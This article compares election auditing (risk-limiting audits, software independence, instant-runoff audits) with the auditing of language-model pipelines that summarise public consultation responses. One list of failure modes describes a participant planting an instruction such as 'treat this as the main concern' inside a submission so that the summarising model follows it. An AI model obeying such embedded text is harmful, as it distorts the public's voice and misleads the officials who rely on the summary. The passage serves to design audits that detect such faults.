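# Auditing AI Systems That Aggregate Public Input

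## How election audits work and how AI systems aggregate public input

Governments, regulators and companies often ask the public for its views on a draft law, a transport scheme or the rules that a chatbot should follow. A well-publicised question can bring in tens of thousands of replies, more than a small team can read closely before its deadline. Many of these organisations now use language models to condense the replies into a list of themes, a summary or a set of principles. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text and writes text in response to a written instruction, called a prompt.

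A submission is one person's input as it arrived, whether a comment, a statement, a vote or an interview transcript. The aggregator is the whole pipeline that turns submissions into one result, including the model, prompts, filters and any human edits. The synthesis is the text the aggregator produces. Auditing an aggregator means checking whether the synthesis follows from the submissions, using evidence that does not depend on the aggregator's own output.

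Elections pose a similar problem that people have worked on for longer. Software that few people can inspect counts millions of ballots and reports a winner. Since the mid-2000s, computer scientists and statisticians have developed ways to give the public good reason to accept the result even when the software might be faulty or hacked. How far these methods apply to AI aggregators is an open question, because an aggregator can produce a different synthesis each time it runs and its partial results often do not add up to the overall result.

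### Evidence-based elections

The traditional safeguard for machine counting is certification, in which an official body tests a voting machine and approves its design, and the machines are trusted from then on. *Evidence-Based Elections* (Stark and Wagner, 2012) proposed that the election itself should produce affirmative evidence that the reported outcome reflects how people voted. It called for more regulation of the evidence trail and less of the equipment. An election run this way ends with a report that there is strong evidence the outcome is right, or that the evidence is not convincing.

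The case against relying on approved machines is that nobody can be sure what software they run on election day. Appel and Stark (2020), in a second article titled *Evidence-Based Elections*, point out that almost all US jurisdictions count votes by computer, and that an attacker who replaces the counting program can move votes without voters or officials noticing. Keeping the machines off the internet does not solve this, because officials have to load each election's contests and candidates onto them, usually from a memory card or USB stick that can also carry malicious software.

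Stark and Wagner's scheme has three parts: a software-independent voting system, a compliance audit and a risk-limiting audit.

A voting system is software-independent if an unnoticed bug or hack can never change the outcome without leaving some way to find out that the outcome is wrong. In practice this means using paper ballots. A voter fills in an oval by hand, a scanner reads the sheet, and people can read the sheet again later. Paper is not enough by itself if a computer marked it. Some touchscreen machines print a completed ballot for the voter to review, but Appel and Stark cite research showing that many voters review it briefly or not at all. In a 2018 election in Tennessee, 47% of the voters studied did not look at the printout, and the others looked at it for an average of 3.9 seconds, on a ballot with 18 contests. In a controlled experiment with machines that deliberately changed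 one vote on every ballot, 7% of voters noticed. Because hardly any voters may have checked their printouts, Appel and Stark do not accept these records as evidence of what voters wanted.

A compliance audit checks whether the stored paper ballots are complete and whether anyone has tampered with them. Staff check that the number of ballots sent to a polling place equals the number that came back voted, spoiled or unused, and that there are no more voted ballots than signatures in the register. They also check seal numbers against their log, review who had custody of the boxes and when, and confirm that every valid vote is among the stored ballots exactly once. For this they count the physical sheets, because the voting system's own figure can't be used to check that system. Without a compliance audit, the rest of the election audit is worth little. Appel and Stark warn that checking a sample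 from an untrustworthy paper trail could even replace a correct result with a wrong one.

The risk-limiting audit comes last. It usually checks a random sample, and it has a guaranteed minimum chance of correcting a wrong outcome before that outcome becomes final. The risk limit is the largest chance that a wrong outcome goes uncorrected. With a risk limit of 5%, a wrong outcome has at least a 95% chance of being corrected. "Outcome" here means who won, which can be right even though the exact tally is normally off by some votes.

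The audit starts by assuming that the reported winner did not win. If so, at most half of the ballots for either the winner or the runner-up are for the winner, and a ballot drawn at random from them has at most an even chance of being one of those. Auditors draw ballots one after another and read them by eye. If well over half are for the reported winner, the assumption becomes hard to sustain, much as a long run of mostly heads counts against a fair coin. The audit stops once the evidence against the assumption is strong enough for the risk limit. Otherwise, auditors continue until they have counted every ballot by hand, and the hand count replaces the reported result. Wisconsin Election Integrity's *An Illustrated Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* includes a version to try at home, adapted from one of Stark's handouts. Black and red playing cards stand for votes, piles of cards stand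 for precincts, and each card drawn raises or lowers confidence in the announced result.

The number of ballots needed depends mostly on the margin, and surprisingly little on the size of the electorate. Appel and Stark use the example of California's 2018 primary for governor, in which the top two candidates advanced. The second-place candidate beat the third by 618,215 votes out of about 7.06 million ballots, a margin of 8.75%. At a risk limit of 5%, auditors who drew ballots and read them would have expected to need 443, provided that the reported result was correct. Auditors who could compare each ballot with the machine's record of it would have needed about 80, if they found no errors. The smaller sample is enough because one misread ballot can change the gap between two candidates by at most two votes. The machines would have had to misread at least one ballot in 23 to produce a wrong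 result, and a random sample of 80 would very probably include at least one of them.

*Auditing Elections*, a set of university course notes, argues that an audit should test whether errors are large enough to change the winner. Before 2006, audits mostly sampled a fixed percentage of votes or precincts, and researchers asked how large the sample had to be to find at least one error. But an audit of hand-marked ballots will nearly always find some ballot that the scanner misread, even when the winner is correct. The notes add that statistics alone cannot overturn a result. Only a full hand count can, and auditors use the sample to decide whether they need one. The method therefore depends on having a procedure, however slow, that everyone accepts as giving the right answer. It is far from obvious what that procedure would be for a written summary.

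If officials know which precincts the auditors will check, they can alter the tallies there first. Appel and Stark report that officials in Cuyahoga County, Ohio, did this after precincts had been drawn for recount. The remedy is for officials to publish their tallies first, then draw the sample in a way that nobody can predict. Colorado, California and Rhode Island have rolled dice in public to seed the random number generator.

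If a record is too large or too private to publish immediately, an office can publish a hash commitment instead. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always produces the same string, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file that produces it. If the office publishes the string on the day it closes the file, anyone who later receives the file can recompute the string and check whether anything in the file has changed.

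### Subtotals that add up

Elections are also easier to check when the result follows from adding up short local subtotals. Counting rules with this property are called summable. Under plurality voting, for example, where each voter picks one candidate and the most votes win, a polling station can count its own ballots, post the totals on the door and send them in. As Chevaleyre, Lang and colleagues describe in *Compiling the votes of a subelectorate*, party delegates can watch the local count, newspapers can print the local figures, and any voter can add them up.

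Instant-runoff voting is not. Voters rank the candidates. The candidate with the fewest first choices is eliminated, each ballot for that candidate moves to its next remaining choice, and this repeats until one candidate is left. Australia, India, Ireland, the UK and the US use the rule in some elections, according to *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting* (de Panafieu, Durand and Lang, 2026). For example, an election might have two districts and three candidates, A, B and C. In the North, the four B voters rank A second and the five C voters rank B second. In the South, the three C voters rank A second.

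| | First choices | Who drops out | Final round | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North (14 voters) | A 5, B 4, C 5 | B | A 9, C 5 | A |
| South (15 voters) | A 5, B 7, C 3 | C | A 8, B 7 | A |
| Both together (29 voters) | A 10, B 11, C 8 | C | B 16, A 13 | B |

A wins in both the North and the South when they are counted separately, but B wins when the same 29 ballots are counted together. Adding up the first choices correctly shows that C is eliminated first, but not where C's eight votes go next. The final rounds don't show this either, because the North's was between A and C and the South's was between A and B. The North's count never used the second choices of its five C voters, and B wins the combined count because of them.

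Stations could publish local figures that would be enough, but instant-runoff requires a lot of them. For plurality, *Voting Compilation Revisited* (Chevaleyre, Lang and Maudet, 2026) lists one score per candidate. For instant-runoff, a station has to report, for each candidate and each possible set of rivals, how many voters rank that candidate above the whole set. With ten candidates, that is ten numbers under plurality and a little over 5,000 under instant-runoff.

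Instant-runoff elections can still be audited. *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits* (Stark, 2020) includes instant-runoff among the rules for which risk-limiting audits exist. Because the rule is not summable, the public cannot check the result by simple addition, which is a real loss. But the rule is fixed, so anyone with the full set of ballot records can rerun the count and must get the same winner. An aggregator that contains a language model may allow neither check, because its partial results cannot be added together and a second run may give a different result.

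### Three kinds of aggregator

An aggregator's output can vary between runs partly because of its language model. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Operators can turn off this random choice, but the wording may still vary because of small numerical differences in how busy servers process requests, or because the supplier replaces the model with a newer version. The order in which the model receives the submissions can also affect the output. The output also depends a good deal on how the pipeline is built, and most pipelines in use are one of three types or a mixture of them.

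**In type (a) systems, people vote on one another's statements, and the vote tallies are used to draft a text.** Polis, an open-source web platform, is the best-known example. A Polis conversation works as follows.

1. The organiser sets a topic and usually writes a few opening statements.
2. Participants see one short statement at a time and click agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements of their own, but they cannot reply to anyone else's.
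3. Moderators can reject statements that are abusive, off topic or repetitive.
4. The software chooses which statement each participant sees next by a weighted random draw, so most people vote on only some of the statements.
5. The votes form a large table, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. The software compresses the table to find the main lines of disagreement, then sorts people who vote alike into a handful of groups.
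6. It reports the statements that set each group apart and those that win agreement in every group.
7. A person or a language model writes a text from the statements that score well.

The scoring in step 6 can rank a statement above one that more people support. Polis measures agreement across groups by estimating the share of each group that agrees with a statement and multiplying the shares together. Suppose one group has 900 people and the other has 100. A statement with 95% support in the large group and 20% in the small one has 875 supporters and scores 0.19. A statement with 80% support in the large group and 70% in the small one has only 790 supporters but scores 0.56, so it ranks higher. Many organisers want this result, but it depends on a choice of scoring method that a reader of the final text would not guess.

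Moderators do the filtering. People also choose the opening statements, set the cut-off score that a statement needs to get into the text, and merge and reword near-duplicates at the end. A random draw decides who sees what, and chance may also affect the grouping, because methods of this sort often begin from arbitrary starting points. The agree and disagree counts for a statement are summable, like plurality votes, but the groups are not. A few hundred extra participants can shift the group boundaries and change every score that depends on them. If the organiser publishes the table of votes, an outsider can still redo everything up to step 6, but the drafting is harder to retrace.

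**In type (b), a model proposes themes, then assigns each submission to them.** This suits a government consultation, where people answer set questions in their own words.

1. Staff or software clean the submissions, removing blanks, duplicates, spam and replies that do not address the question.
2. The model receives batches of submissions, or a sample of them, and proposes themes such as "worried about cost" or "wants a later start date".
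3. The model or an analyst condenses the many overlapping proposals into one list.
4. Analysts edit the list and settle it.
5. The model takes each submission in turn, together with the fixed list, and marks which themes it contains. It may mark several, or none. This step is theme mapping.
6. The software counts the submissions under each theme, and someone drafts a report around the counts.

The pipeline divides into two parts after step 4. By then, each submission has its own labels and the counts are sums of those labels, so each half of the submissions can be tallied separately and the two tallies added. A person can read any submission, decide which themes it contains and compare that answer with the model's, much as an election auditor compares a ballot with the machine's record of it. The model might label a borderline submission differently on another run, but each such change affects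 only that submission's labels and what it adds to the counts, and the changes can be counted.

The steps before the joint are much looser. The choice of themes depends on which submissions went into which batch, on the model's random draws, and on what the analysts found important or politically convenient. If "worried about cost" and "worried about cost to small firms" become one theme, no later count can separate them. A concern left off the list gets no count, however many people raised it, even if every label in step 5 is correct. The cleaning in step 1 can do similar harm. Thousands of identical campaign letters might count as thousands of submissions or as one, and the tallies will look equally precise either way.

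**In type (c), a model writes the synthesis directly from the free text**, without a vote table or a list of themes. A model can process only a limited amount of text at a time, so it usually processes large collections in stages.

1. Staff or software filter the submissions, as in type (b).
2. The software divides them into batches small enough for the model.
3. The model summarises each batch.
4. The model merges the batch summaries, in several rounds if there are many, until one text is left.
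5. An editor may revise it.

People choose the batch size, the wording of the prompts and the length of the summaries, and each choice affects what reaches the final summary. If the software shuffles submissions, which ones share a batch is random, and the wording at every stage is also partly random. The most important filtering happens in steps 3 and 4, where the model omits material to keep the summary short, and normally no log records what it omitted.

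If an AI system processes 10,000 submissions in 100 batches of 100 and is prompted to list the five most common points in each batch, an unusual point made by 200 people could easily be left out of every list, because it would appear only twice per batch if spread evenly. If the software batches by date, 30 people who wrote in on the same afternoon may all land in one batch and get their point through to the next round. Shuffling the submissions would prevent that clustering, but the point made by 200 people could still be lost.

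Merging batch summaries runs into a problem that also arises in voting. Chevaleyre and colleagues give an example in which two of three voters prefer *a* to *b*, but the record shows only that a majority prefers *a*. Two more voters then arrive, both preferring *b*. This puts *b* ahead by three to two, but nobody can tell this from the record, because the first majority might have been three to nothing. Similarly, the merging step cannot recover from a batch summary such as "most respondents opposed the fee" how large the majority was or how many people in the batch mentioned the fee. A designer can ask the model to carry numbers forward from each batch, but those numbers are the model's own estimates, and the submissions have no labels for an auditor to check them against.

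## Software independence as a test for language-model aggregation

Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*, proposed a way to classify voting systems without judging their code. A system is software-independent if an undetected fault in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the election's outcome. It is strongly software-independent if officials can also correct a detected error in the outcome without rerunning the election.

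A touchscreen voting machine with no paper record is software-dependent. If it prints a record that each voter can check, it is software-independent. It is strongly software-independent only if the law lets officials use the paper as the official ballot. If the paper can only show that something went wrong, people have to vote again.

The revised paper *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems* (Rivest, 2008) adds a thought experiment in which an attacker can secretly replace any of the system's software. If the attacker can then change the winner without fear of detection, the system is software-dependent. The attacker also represents ordinary bugs that testers miss.

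Testing is a poor substitute for software independence. Rivest and Wack mention a voting machine that held only 3,000 votes when officials expected it to hold 10,000. It lost 4,400 votes and forced a partial rerun of the election, and Rivest and Wack doubt that test votes on election day would have caught the fault. *They may look and look, yet not see* (2019) gives lower bounds showing that tests of ballot-printing machines cannot reliably detect outcome-changing faults, partly because voters can interact with a machine in a huge number of ways. A language model accepts any text, so good scores on past consultations are weak evidence of how it will perform on the next one.

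### Who can prove that something went wrong

The definition leaves open who does the detecting. Appel, DeMillo and Stark (2020), in *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters*, describe a voter who touches candidate A on a screen and gets a paper ballot marked for B. She has detected the error, but she can't prove it, because nobody else saw where she touched the screen. They therefore define two stricter properties:

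- A voting system is **contestable** if a software fault that makes the outcome wrong always leaves evidence that people can show to everyone else.
- A voting system is **defensible** if officials can always back up a correct outcome with evidence that convinces the public, whatever malfunctions occurred along the way.

Without the second property, anyone can claim that a sound election went wrong, and officials cannot disprove it. The property matters even more for summaries because every summary leaves things out. A group whose objection is missing can always complain, whether or not the omission was a fault.

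*A Declaration of Software Independence* (Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) points out that the original definition of software independence, read literally, does not penalize false alarms, so a system that rejected every result would pass. The paper's version uses the largest chance that the checks reject an acceptable outcome and the largest chance that they accept an unacceptable one. Rejecting results by tossing a coin makes the two add up to one, so useful checks must bring the sum below one. For a risk-limiting audit of securely stored, hand-marked ballots, the first is zero and the second is the audit's risk limit.

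They also tie software independence to a particular set of checks, which must be lawful and affordable. In principle, somebody could detect almost any fault in a synthesis by reading all 10,000 submissions. If nobody has the time or the right to do that, the aggregator still depends on its software.

### Applying the test to the three pipelines

Suppose that an outsider has every submission exactly as it arrived, plus whatever the organiser publishes, but no access to the running system. Five things could go wrong without any announcement:

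1. The supplier replaces the model with a different version.
2. Someone edits a prompt.
3. A filter drops submissions that it should have kept.
4. A participant hides instructions in a submission, such as "treat this as the main concern". The model receives prompts and submissions alike as text, and may follow the instruction.
5. The operator runs the aggregator many times and publishes the run he likes.

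| | (a) Votes, then a drafted text | (b) Theme mapping | (c) Direct summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | Vote scores stay checkable; the draft may shift | Bad labels turn up when people read a sample | Visible only if a checkable claim is false |
| Edited prompt | As above | As above; a slanted theme list leaves submissions that fit no theme | A change of emphasis may leave no trace |
| Dropped entries | Rejected statements are visible, but nobody voted on them | Submissions are missing from the label file | Normally no record of what the model read |
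| Hidden instructions | Scores unaffected; the draft may shift | That submission's labels are wrong; the theme list may be affected | The instruction is findable, its effect is hard to prove |
| Chosen run | Operator can choose among groupings and drafts | Little room in the labels, much more in the theme list | Not detectable from one text |

In type (a), where people vote on short statements, the outsider can recompute the scores from the table of votes and see which statements qualified. The model only drafts the final text, a page that a reader can check against the twenty winning statements in a few minutes. The weak point is the earlier step in which the software chooses which statements each participant sees. If it shows a statement mostly to people likely to reject it, the score is misleading even though every recorded vote is genuine. Rivest describes the same problem with a voting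 screen that displays one candidate's name slightly brighter. He treats it as outside the scope of software independence because there is no correct outcome to compare with until the voter has chosen.

Type (b), where the model labels each submission with themes from a fixed list, is most like a paper-ballot election because anyone with the text can dispute any label. A person who reads submission 4,117 and finds a complaint about cost that the model didn't label has evidence that other people can examine. They can detect the error without knowing whether it came from a new model, an edited prompt or a hidden instruction. Finding the cause is a separate task, and the *Report of the Auditability Working Group* from NIST, the US standards institute, lists detecting errors and diagnosing faults as separate features of an auditable system.

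The theme list is harder to check. If it omits a concern that many people raised, a reader of a sample will keep finding submissions that fit no theme. That is public evidence of a gap, though people may disagree about whether the gap is an error.

In type (c), where the model writes the summary straight from the text, the only claims to check are the summary's own sentences. "Most respondents opposed the fee" can be checked against the submissions. "Respondents raised a range of concerns about the fee" fits nearly any collection of submissions, so no software fault can make it detectably wrong. A type (c) aggregator is therefore software-independent only for sentences definite enough to check. An organiser can increase that independence by prompting the model for definite claims rather than letting it write vaguely.

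### Why batch summaries do not add up

Batch summaries cannot be added up like the subtotals of a plurality vote, even when the model makes no mistakes and nothing is random. Suppose nine people write in, five mainly about noise and four mainly about cost. An aggregator splits the comments into batches of three, keeps the most common concern in each batch, and reports the concern that leads in the most batches. It can report cost, because cost leads in two of the three batches if one batch contains only noise comments and the other two each contain one noise comment and two cost comments.

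| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Reported main concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One way to batch | noise, noise, cost | noise, noise, cost | noise, cost, cost | Noise |
| Another way | noise, noise, noise | noise, cost, cost | noise, cost, cost | Cost |

Every batch summary in the table is accurate. An observer who checked all three in the bottom row would approve each one, but the reported concern would still be the one fewer people raised.

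The order of merging can also change which points survive. Suppose that each summary has room for two points, and that the aggregator merges two summaries by keeping the points they share and filling any remaining space from the one it received first. Three batch summaries list fares and noise, noise and trees, and trees and fares, so each point appears in exactly two batches. Merging the first two summaries gives noise and fares, and adding the third leaves fares and noise, so trees disappear. If the aggregator instead merges the second and third and then adds the first, trees survive and fares disappear.

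*Distributed Monitoring of Election Winners* (2018) describes a line of research on how long a single message from one part of an electorate to the other must be for the winner to be determined. Instant-runoff voting needs a long message, but its rule is precise enough for researchers to work out what the message must contain. A prompt such as "merge these summaries and keep the most important points" is too vague for that. Any detail in any submission might matter once the other batches arrive, so the only message certain to be sufficient is the full text of the submissions.

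This means that regional offices cannot each summarise their own submissions, publish the summary and let local observers vouch for the national result. Somebody has to hold all the submissions in one place, and outsiders need reason to believe that the collection is complete. Type (b) avoids the problem once the theme list is final, because the offices' label counts can be added together.

### Checking the outcome without repeating the computation

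An audit can work without subtotals. In instant-runoff elections, for example, auditors don't need to repeat the eliminations. *RAIRE* (Blom, Stuckey and Teague, 2019) describes a program that reads the machine's ballot records and lists simple comparisons between candidates. If all the comparisons are true, the reported winner won. The auditors test each comparison on a random sample of paper ballots, as though it were a two-candidate election, and do a full hand count if the evidence stays weak.

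Auditors may have to check a contest between two candidates who were not close to winning. *RAIRE* gives an example with 60,000 ballots in which candidate 4 beats candidate 1 in the final round by 30,000 to 26,000. In the first round, candidate 3 is eliminated with 9,000 votes, just behind candidate 2 with 10,000. If candidate 2 had been eliminated first, those 10,000 ballots would have moved to candidate 3, candidate 4 would have been eliminated next, and candidate 1 would have won. The auditors therefore have to check the contest between candidates 2 and 3. In other elections, the order of early eliminations doesn't affect the winner, so auditors can ignore it.

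Blom, Conway and colleagues (2020), in *You can do RLAs for IRV*, tried the method on the mail ballots from San Francisco's 2019 election for district attorney. Four candidates can drop out in 24 orders, and 18 of those would elect someone other than the reported winner. Eleven comparisons were enough to rule out all 18. The auditors tested all eleven comparisons with a single sample of 200 ballots and reached an estimated risk of 0.003, against a limit of 0.05. Three pairs of people entered the ballot data in under an hour, excluding the time to fetch the paper. The pilot could not confirm the election result, since Suzy Loftus won the mail ballots and Chesa Boudin won overall.

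Nobody has to trust the program that chose the comparisons, because an observer can use a diagram of all possible elimination orders to check that every order with a different winner is ruled out. *Adaptively Weighted Audits of Instant-Runoff Voting Elections* (2023) presents a method that doesn't need machine ballot records either. According to *Improving the Computational Efficiency of Adaptive Audits of IRV Elections* (2024), that method also performs better than RAIRE when the machine's records imply the wrong elimination order but the right winner.

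An auditor of a synthesis can take the same approach. To test "most respondents opposed the fee", she draws submissions at random, reads them and counts how many opposed it. She does not need to know the batch size, merging order, prompts or model. A true statement passes even if the aggregator reached it through a faulty process, just as a correct election result passes despite harmless scanner misreadings. The analogy is weaker in one respect, because the instant-runoff rule determines which comparisons are enough to establish the winner, whereas an organiser has to decide which claims, if true, would make a summary acceptable. To do that, the organiser needs to define what makes a summary wrong.

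### Random results and chosen runs

Randomness alone does not break software independence. Rivest considers voting rules that settle some questions, such as ties, by chance. He accepts a system whose software settles them differently each time, provided every result is legally acceptable given the recorded votes. Jamroga and colleagues call an outcome admissible if the correct system would produce it at least sometimes.

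New South Wales, in Australia, has used a random count in local council elections. Each council fills several seats at once, and a candidate with more votes than she needs passes the surplus on. The software randomly samples which ballots to pass on, so the same votes can elect different people on different runs. In *An analysis of New South Wales electronic vote counting*, Conway, Blom and colleagues (2016) rewrote the counting program from the official specification and ran the count for each 2012 contest a million times. Anne Connon, a candidate in Mosman, had a 96.8% chance of winning a seat but was not elected.

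The researchers found an error in the count for the town of Griffith. Candidate Paul Rossetto passed the threshold when he received 99 votes from an eliminated rival. As they read the rules, only those 99 should have been available to pass on, but the official software used 182, including 83 he had received earlier. They estimated that the mistake cut Rina Mercuri's chance of a seat from about 91% to about 10%, and she lost. A voting expert had certified the specification, and a testing company had certified the program. The researchers warned that the rules were ambiguous and that their own code might have bugs, but the electoral commission corrected its program after they reported the problem.

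Even under the corrected rule, Mercuri would have lost about one time in eleven, so the list of winners could not prove that anything was wrong. The error was visible in the round-by-round figures that the commission had published, which showed 182 votes where there should have been 99. An organiser who publishes the batch summaries and draft theme lists gives outsiders a similar chance to find errors, even when the final text is one of many acceptable ones.

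No such record exposes an operator who chooses among genuine runs. Suppose an aggregator leaves out an awkward concern in one run out of ten. An operator who runs it 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one summary without the concern, and can publish that one. An outsider with the same model and prompts might rerun it a hundred times and find the concern in about 90 of the results. But an honest operator who ran it once would also have published a summary without the concern one time in ten, so the outsider can't tell selection from bad luck like Connon's. Jamroga and colleagues reach the same conclusion about ties. They argue that one run cannot show whether the software excluded other possible results, so the random choice has to happen outside the software, for example by a public coin toss.

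For New South Wales, Conway and colleagues proposed publishing the votes first and then drawing a seed in public, with dice or a lottery machine. The seed is a number that determines every "random" choice the counting program makes, so anyone could then repeat the count exactly. A witness at a hearing of the NSW Parliament said that random sampling would make a full recount very difficult, if not impossible, and preferred a system that passes on a fraction of every vote. A language model on a supplier's servers is a harder case than either system, because its output can vary even with the random choice turned off.

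The organiser can also limit which outputs the operator can choose from. If the rules state beforehand that a summary must mention every concern raised by at least 5% of respondents, then a summary that omits one is wrong, however the operator produced it, and a sample of responses can reveal the omission. The operator can still rerun the model until it gives a favourable tone or order of points. So auditors can check a random aggregator with no usable subtotals for whatever the organiser has fixed in advance, but for the rest, the public needs control over the random choices.

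### Human analysts and the fallback

Before language models, civil servants or contractors read the submissions and wrote the summary, and nobody could observe their reasoning either. It seems unfair to demand of a model what people never provided, and much of this objection is right. Appel and Stark accept that hand counting, like every other method, is open to mistakes and manipulation. Rivest and Wack note that one could define independence from other parts of a voting system, such as its poll workers, and Jamroga and colleagues use "software" for whatever might misbehave, which may include more than code. A summary that a consultant writes alone from unpublished letters fails the same test.

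A hand count is convincing because rival parties can watch it and argue over a particular ballot, rather than because it is accurate. Human judgement can still do the checking for the same reason. Jamroga and colleagues describe an election in which one trusted person counts the paper in private, compares it with the machine's total and raises an alarm if they differ. This is software-independent by their definition, since the trusted person can catch any software fault, but voters and observers can't verify the result because that person could report a false one. The public likewise can't verify the result when a ministry privately checks its own AI summary and announces that it passed.

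Using a second model as the checker doesn't help much. Rivest and Wack recommended dropping a draft requirement that would have let two electronic systems from different vendors verify each other's records, because the result would still depend on software. Two language models may also miss the same errors, since their suppliers train them on much of the same text.

Strong independence requires a fallback that produces the right result from the stored submissions. A new run of the same aggregator doesn't qualify. Appel and colleagues make the same point about voting machines that allow errors to be detected but not corrected, since an election rerun on those machines may have to be rerun again. The organiser has to name the fallback before publishing the synthesis and commit to replacing the synthesis if the two disagree. Otherwise the submissions can reveal an error but not correct it, like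 a paper trail with no legal force.

Outsiders prompted a correction of this sort in Oakland, California, in 2022, after officials set up the election tally software incorrectly for ballots on which voters had skipped a ranking. According to KTVU's *Election error in Alameda County names new winner in District 4 race*, the advocacy group FairVote noticed the discrepancy by running the count itself. The county registrar then applied the right setting to the same ballots and got a different winner for one school board seat, as Ballotpedia (2023) reported. A badly edited prompt might have much the same effect as the wrong setting did. In Oakland, the stored votes and a fixed counting rule were enough to correct the error.

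For type (b), the equivalent is labelling every submission by hand under written coding rules, which is slow but gives a definite answer for a given theme list. A type (c) summary has no established equivalent, because a second team of readers would write a different text, with no way to tell which was correct. The organiser could have people check each factual claim against hand-labelled submissions and rewrite it, which amounts to adding a type (b) pipeline. In type (a), anyone can recompute the scores and redraft the text. But if moderators wrongly rejected a statement, nobody voted on it, and the organiser would have to reopen the conversation to find out how people would have voted.

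## Whether an AI-written synthesis has a correct outcome

A risk-limiting audit depends on agreement about the correct outcome, which is the winner that a full hand count of the ballots would show. A hand count can settle the matter because nearly everyone reads a filled-in oval the same way. But a submission such as "I'd pay the fee if the buses ran on time" could count as support, opposition or a complaint about buses. There are also many honest ways to condense 10,000 submissions into two pages.

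Before anyone can audit a synthesis, the organiser has to define what would make it correct. It might be correct if it matches what the declared procedure yields on the stored submissions, if careful human coders would reach the same conclusions, if it meets a stated condition for representing the participants, or if the participants endorse it after reading it. The same text can meet one of these standards and fail another.

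### Recomputation

Under recomputation, a result is correct if anyone who applies the declared procedure to the stored submissions gets the same result. The auditor doesn't have to interpret anybody's words. This test works well for the vote scores in a Polis conversation, and for theme counts once every submission is labeled.

One objection is that an operator can faithfully follow a bad procedure. If batching loses a point that many people made, an auditor who repeats the procedure will get the same result and judge it correct. Elections avoid much of this trouble because a legislature has usually adopted the counting rule in public, whereas nobody has debated or voted on a contractor's prompt.

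The other objection is that a language model could produce almost any fluent text. When a procedure has random steps, an auditor can only check whether the published result is one of its possible outputs. This check is useful for a random ballot count, because the rules make many lists of winners impossible. It rules out very little for a language model, which gives almost every next word some probability, however small. The organiser would have to set a limit on how improbable a text may be, or make the run exactly repeatable.

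### A human recount

A human recount is the closest equivalent to counting ballots by hand. By this standard, a synthesis is correct if careful people who read the submissions would reach the same conclusions. The advantage is that others can check a disputed reading against the text. Official evaluations of consultation tools mostly use this standard, although they find that human coders often disagree.

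The standard works better for labels than for the list of themes. *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026) compared a model-based pipeline with a human annotator at thematic analysis, in which researchers attach short labels called codes to passages of text and then group the codes into themes. The pipeline produced an average of 2.33 codes per passage and the human 1.85. The human also sorted the material into more themes, which were smaller. The difference between the two sets of themes doesn't show that either is wrong. Independent experts also judged whether each code was well grounded in its passage, which a reader can do without producing the same code.

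Agreement also depends on how abstract a theme is. In *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (2026), a human-robot interaction study, human researchers identified power dynamics as a single theme, while the model spread it over several categories. The study tested only one model. It acknowledges that human researchers also interpret from their own position, but argues that their expertise and accountability to participants partly make up for this.

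People who judge finished work may also reward good writing. In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025), four evaluators chose between human and model codes without knowing which were which, and picked the model's 61% of the time. The study suggests that polish and readability may explain this, though the evaluators credited the human codes with thematic depth. Blind review, in which human coders do their own coding before they see the machine's answer, avoids this problem because there is no finished text to influence them.

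A recount also requires a record of which comments were coded. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested four language models on 1,260 public comments about a US rule on what shops must stock if they accept food benefits. Three experts had already coded 303 of those comments for an earlier publication, but it did not report which 303, so Najera and colleagues could not match the experts' labels to comments and had to label 150 themselves.

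### A representation criterion

An organiser can accept any text that meets a stated condition, rather than looking for one right text. The best-developed conditions come from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting. *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) considers elections in which voters approve as many candidates as they like and a rule picks a committee. If *n* voters elect *k* members, a group of *n*/*k* voters is large enough to deserve one member. A committee fails **justified representation** if, in some group of at least that size, all the voters approve the same candidate but none approves anyone on the committee. The paper proves that at least one committee satisfies the condition whatever the ballots are.

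To apply this to a synthesis, replace the candidates with statements and the committee with a slate, which is the set of statements that the synthesis contains. For example, suppose that 12 people reply to a consultation on a charge for driving into a town centre, and the synthesis has room for 3 statements. Any 4 people who agree on something can then claim a place. Eight people support the charge and four oppose it, and there are five statements to choose from:

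- A: The charge would cut traffic.
- B: The charge would pay for better buses.
- C: The charge would make the air cleaner.
- D: The charge would hurt shops.
- E: The charge is unfair to people on low pay.

Suppose every supporter agrees with only A, B and C, and every opponent with only D and E. There are ten possible slates of three different statements.

| Kind of slate | Example | Number of such slates | Justified representation | Balanced version |
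|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three supporting statements | A, B, C | 1 | Fails | Fails |
| Two supporting, one opposing | A, B, D | 6 | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| One supporting, two opposing | A, D, E | 3 | Satisfied | Fails |

The slate A, B, C fails because all four opponents agree with D but with nothing on the slate. The slate A, D, E passes the plain condition, since everyone agrees with at least one statement on it. But two of its three statements represent the same third of the people.

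*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) introduced **balanced justified representation** to rule out such slates. Each person is matched to one statement, with the numbers at each statement as equal as possible. The slate passes if some such matching leaves no group of *n*/*k* people with a shared complaint. A group has a shared complaint if all its members rate some statement at or above a certain level, while each rates his own matched statement below that level. With the slate A, D, E, only four supporters fit at A, so the other four are matched to D or E. All four of them agree with B, so the slate fails. The slate A, B, D passes because everyone can be matched to a statement he agrees with.

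Both conditions protect only groups above a certain size. If one opponent had been a supporter instead, the three remaining opponents would have been too few to be protected, and A, B, C would have satisfied both conditions. With 10,000 people and a slate of five statements, the threshold is 2,000, so an acceptable slate could omit a concern that 1,900 people share. That may be tolerable in a summary of public opinion, but the conditions are a poor test for a consultation in which one respondent may have spotted a legal flaw that nobody else noticed.

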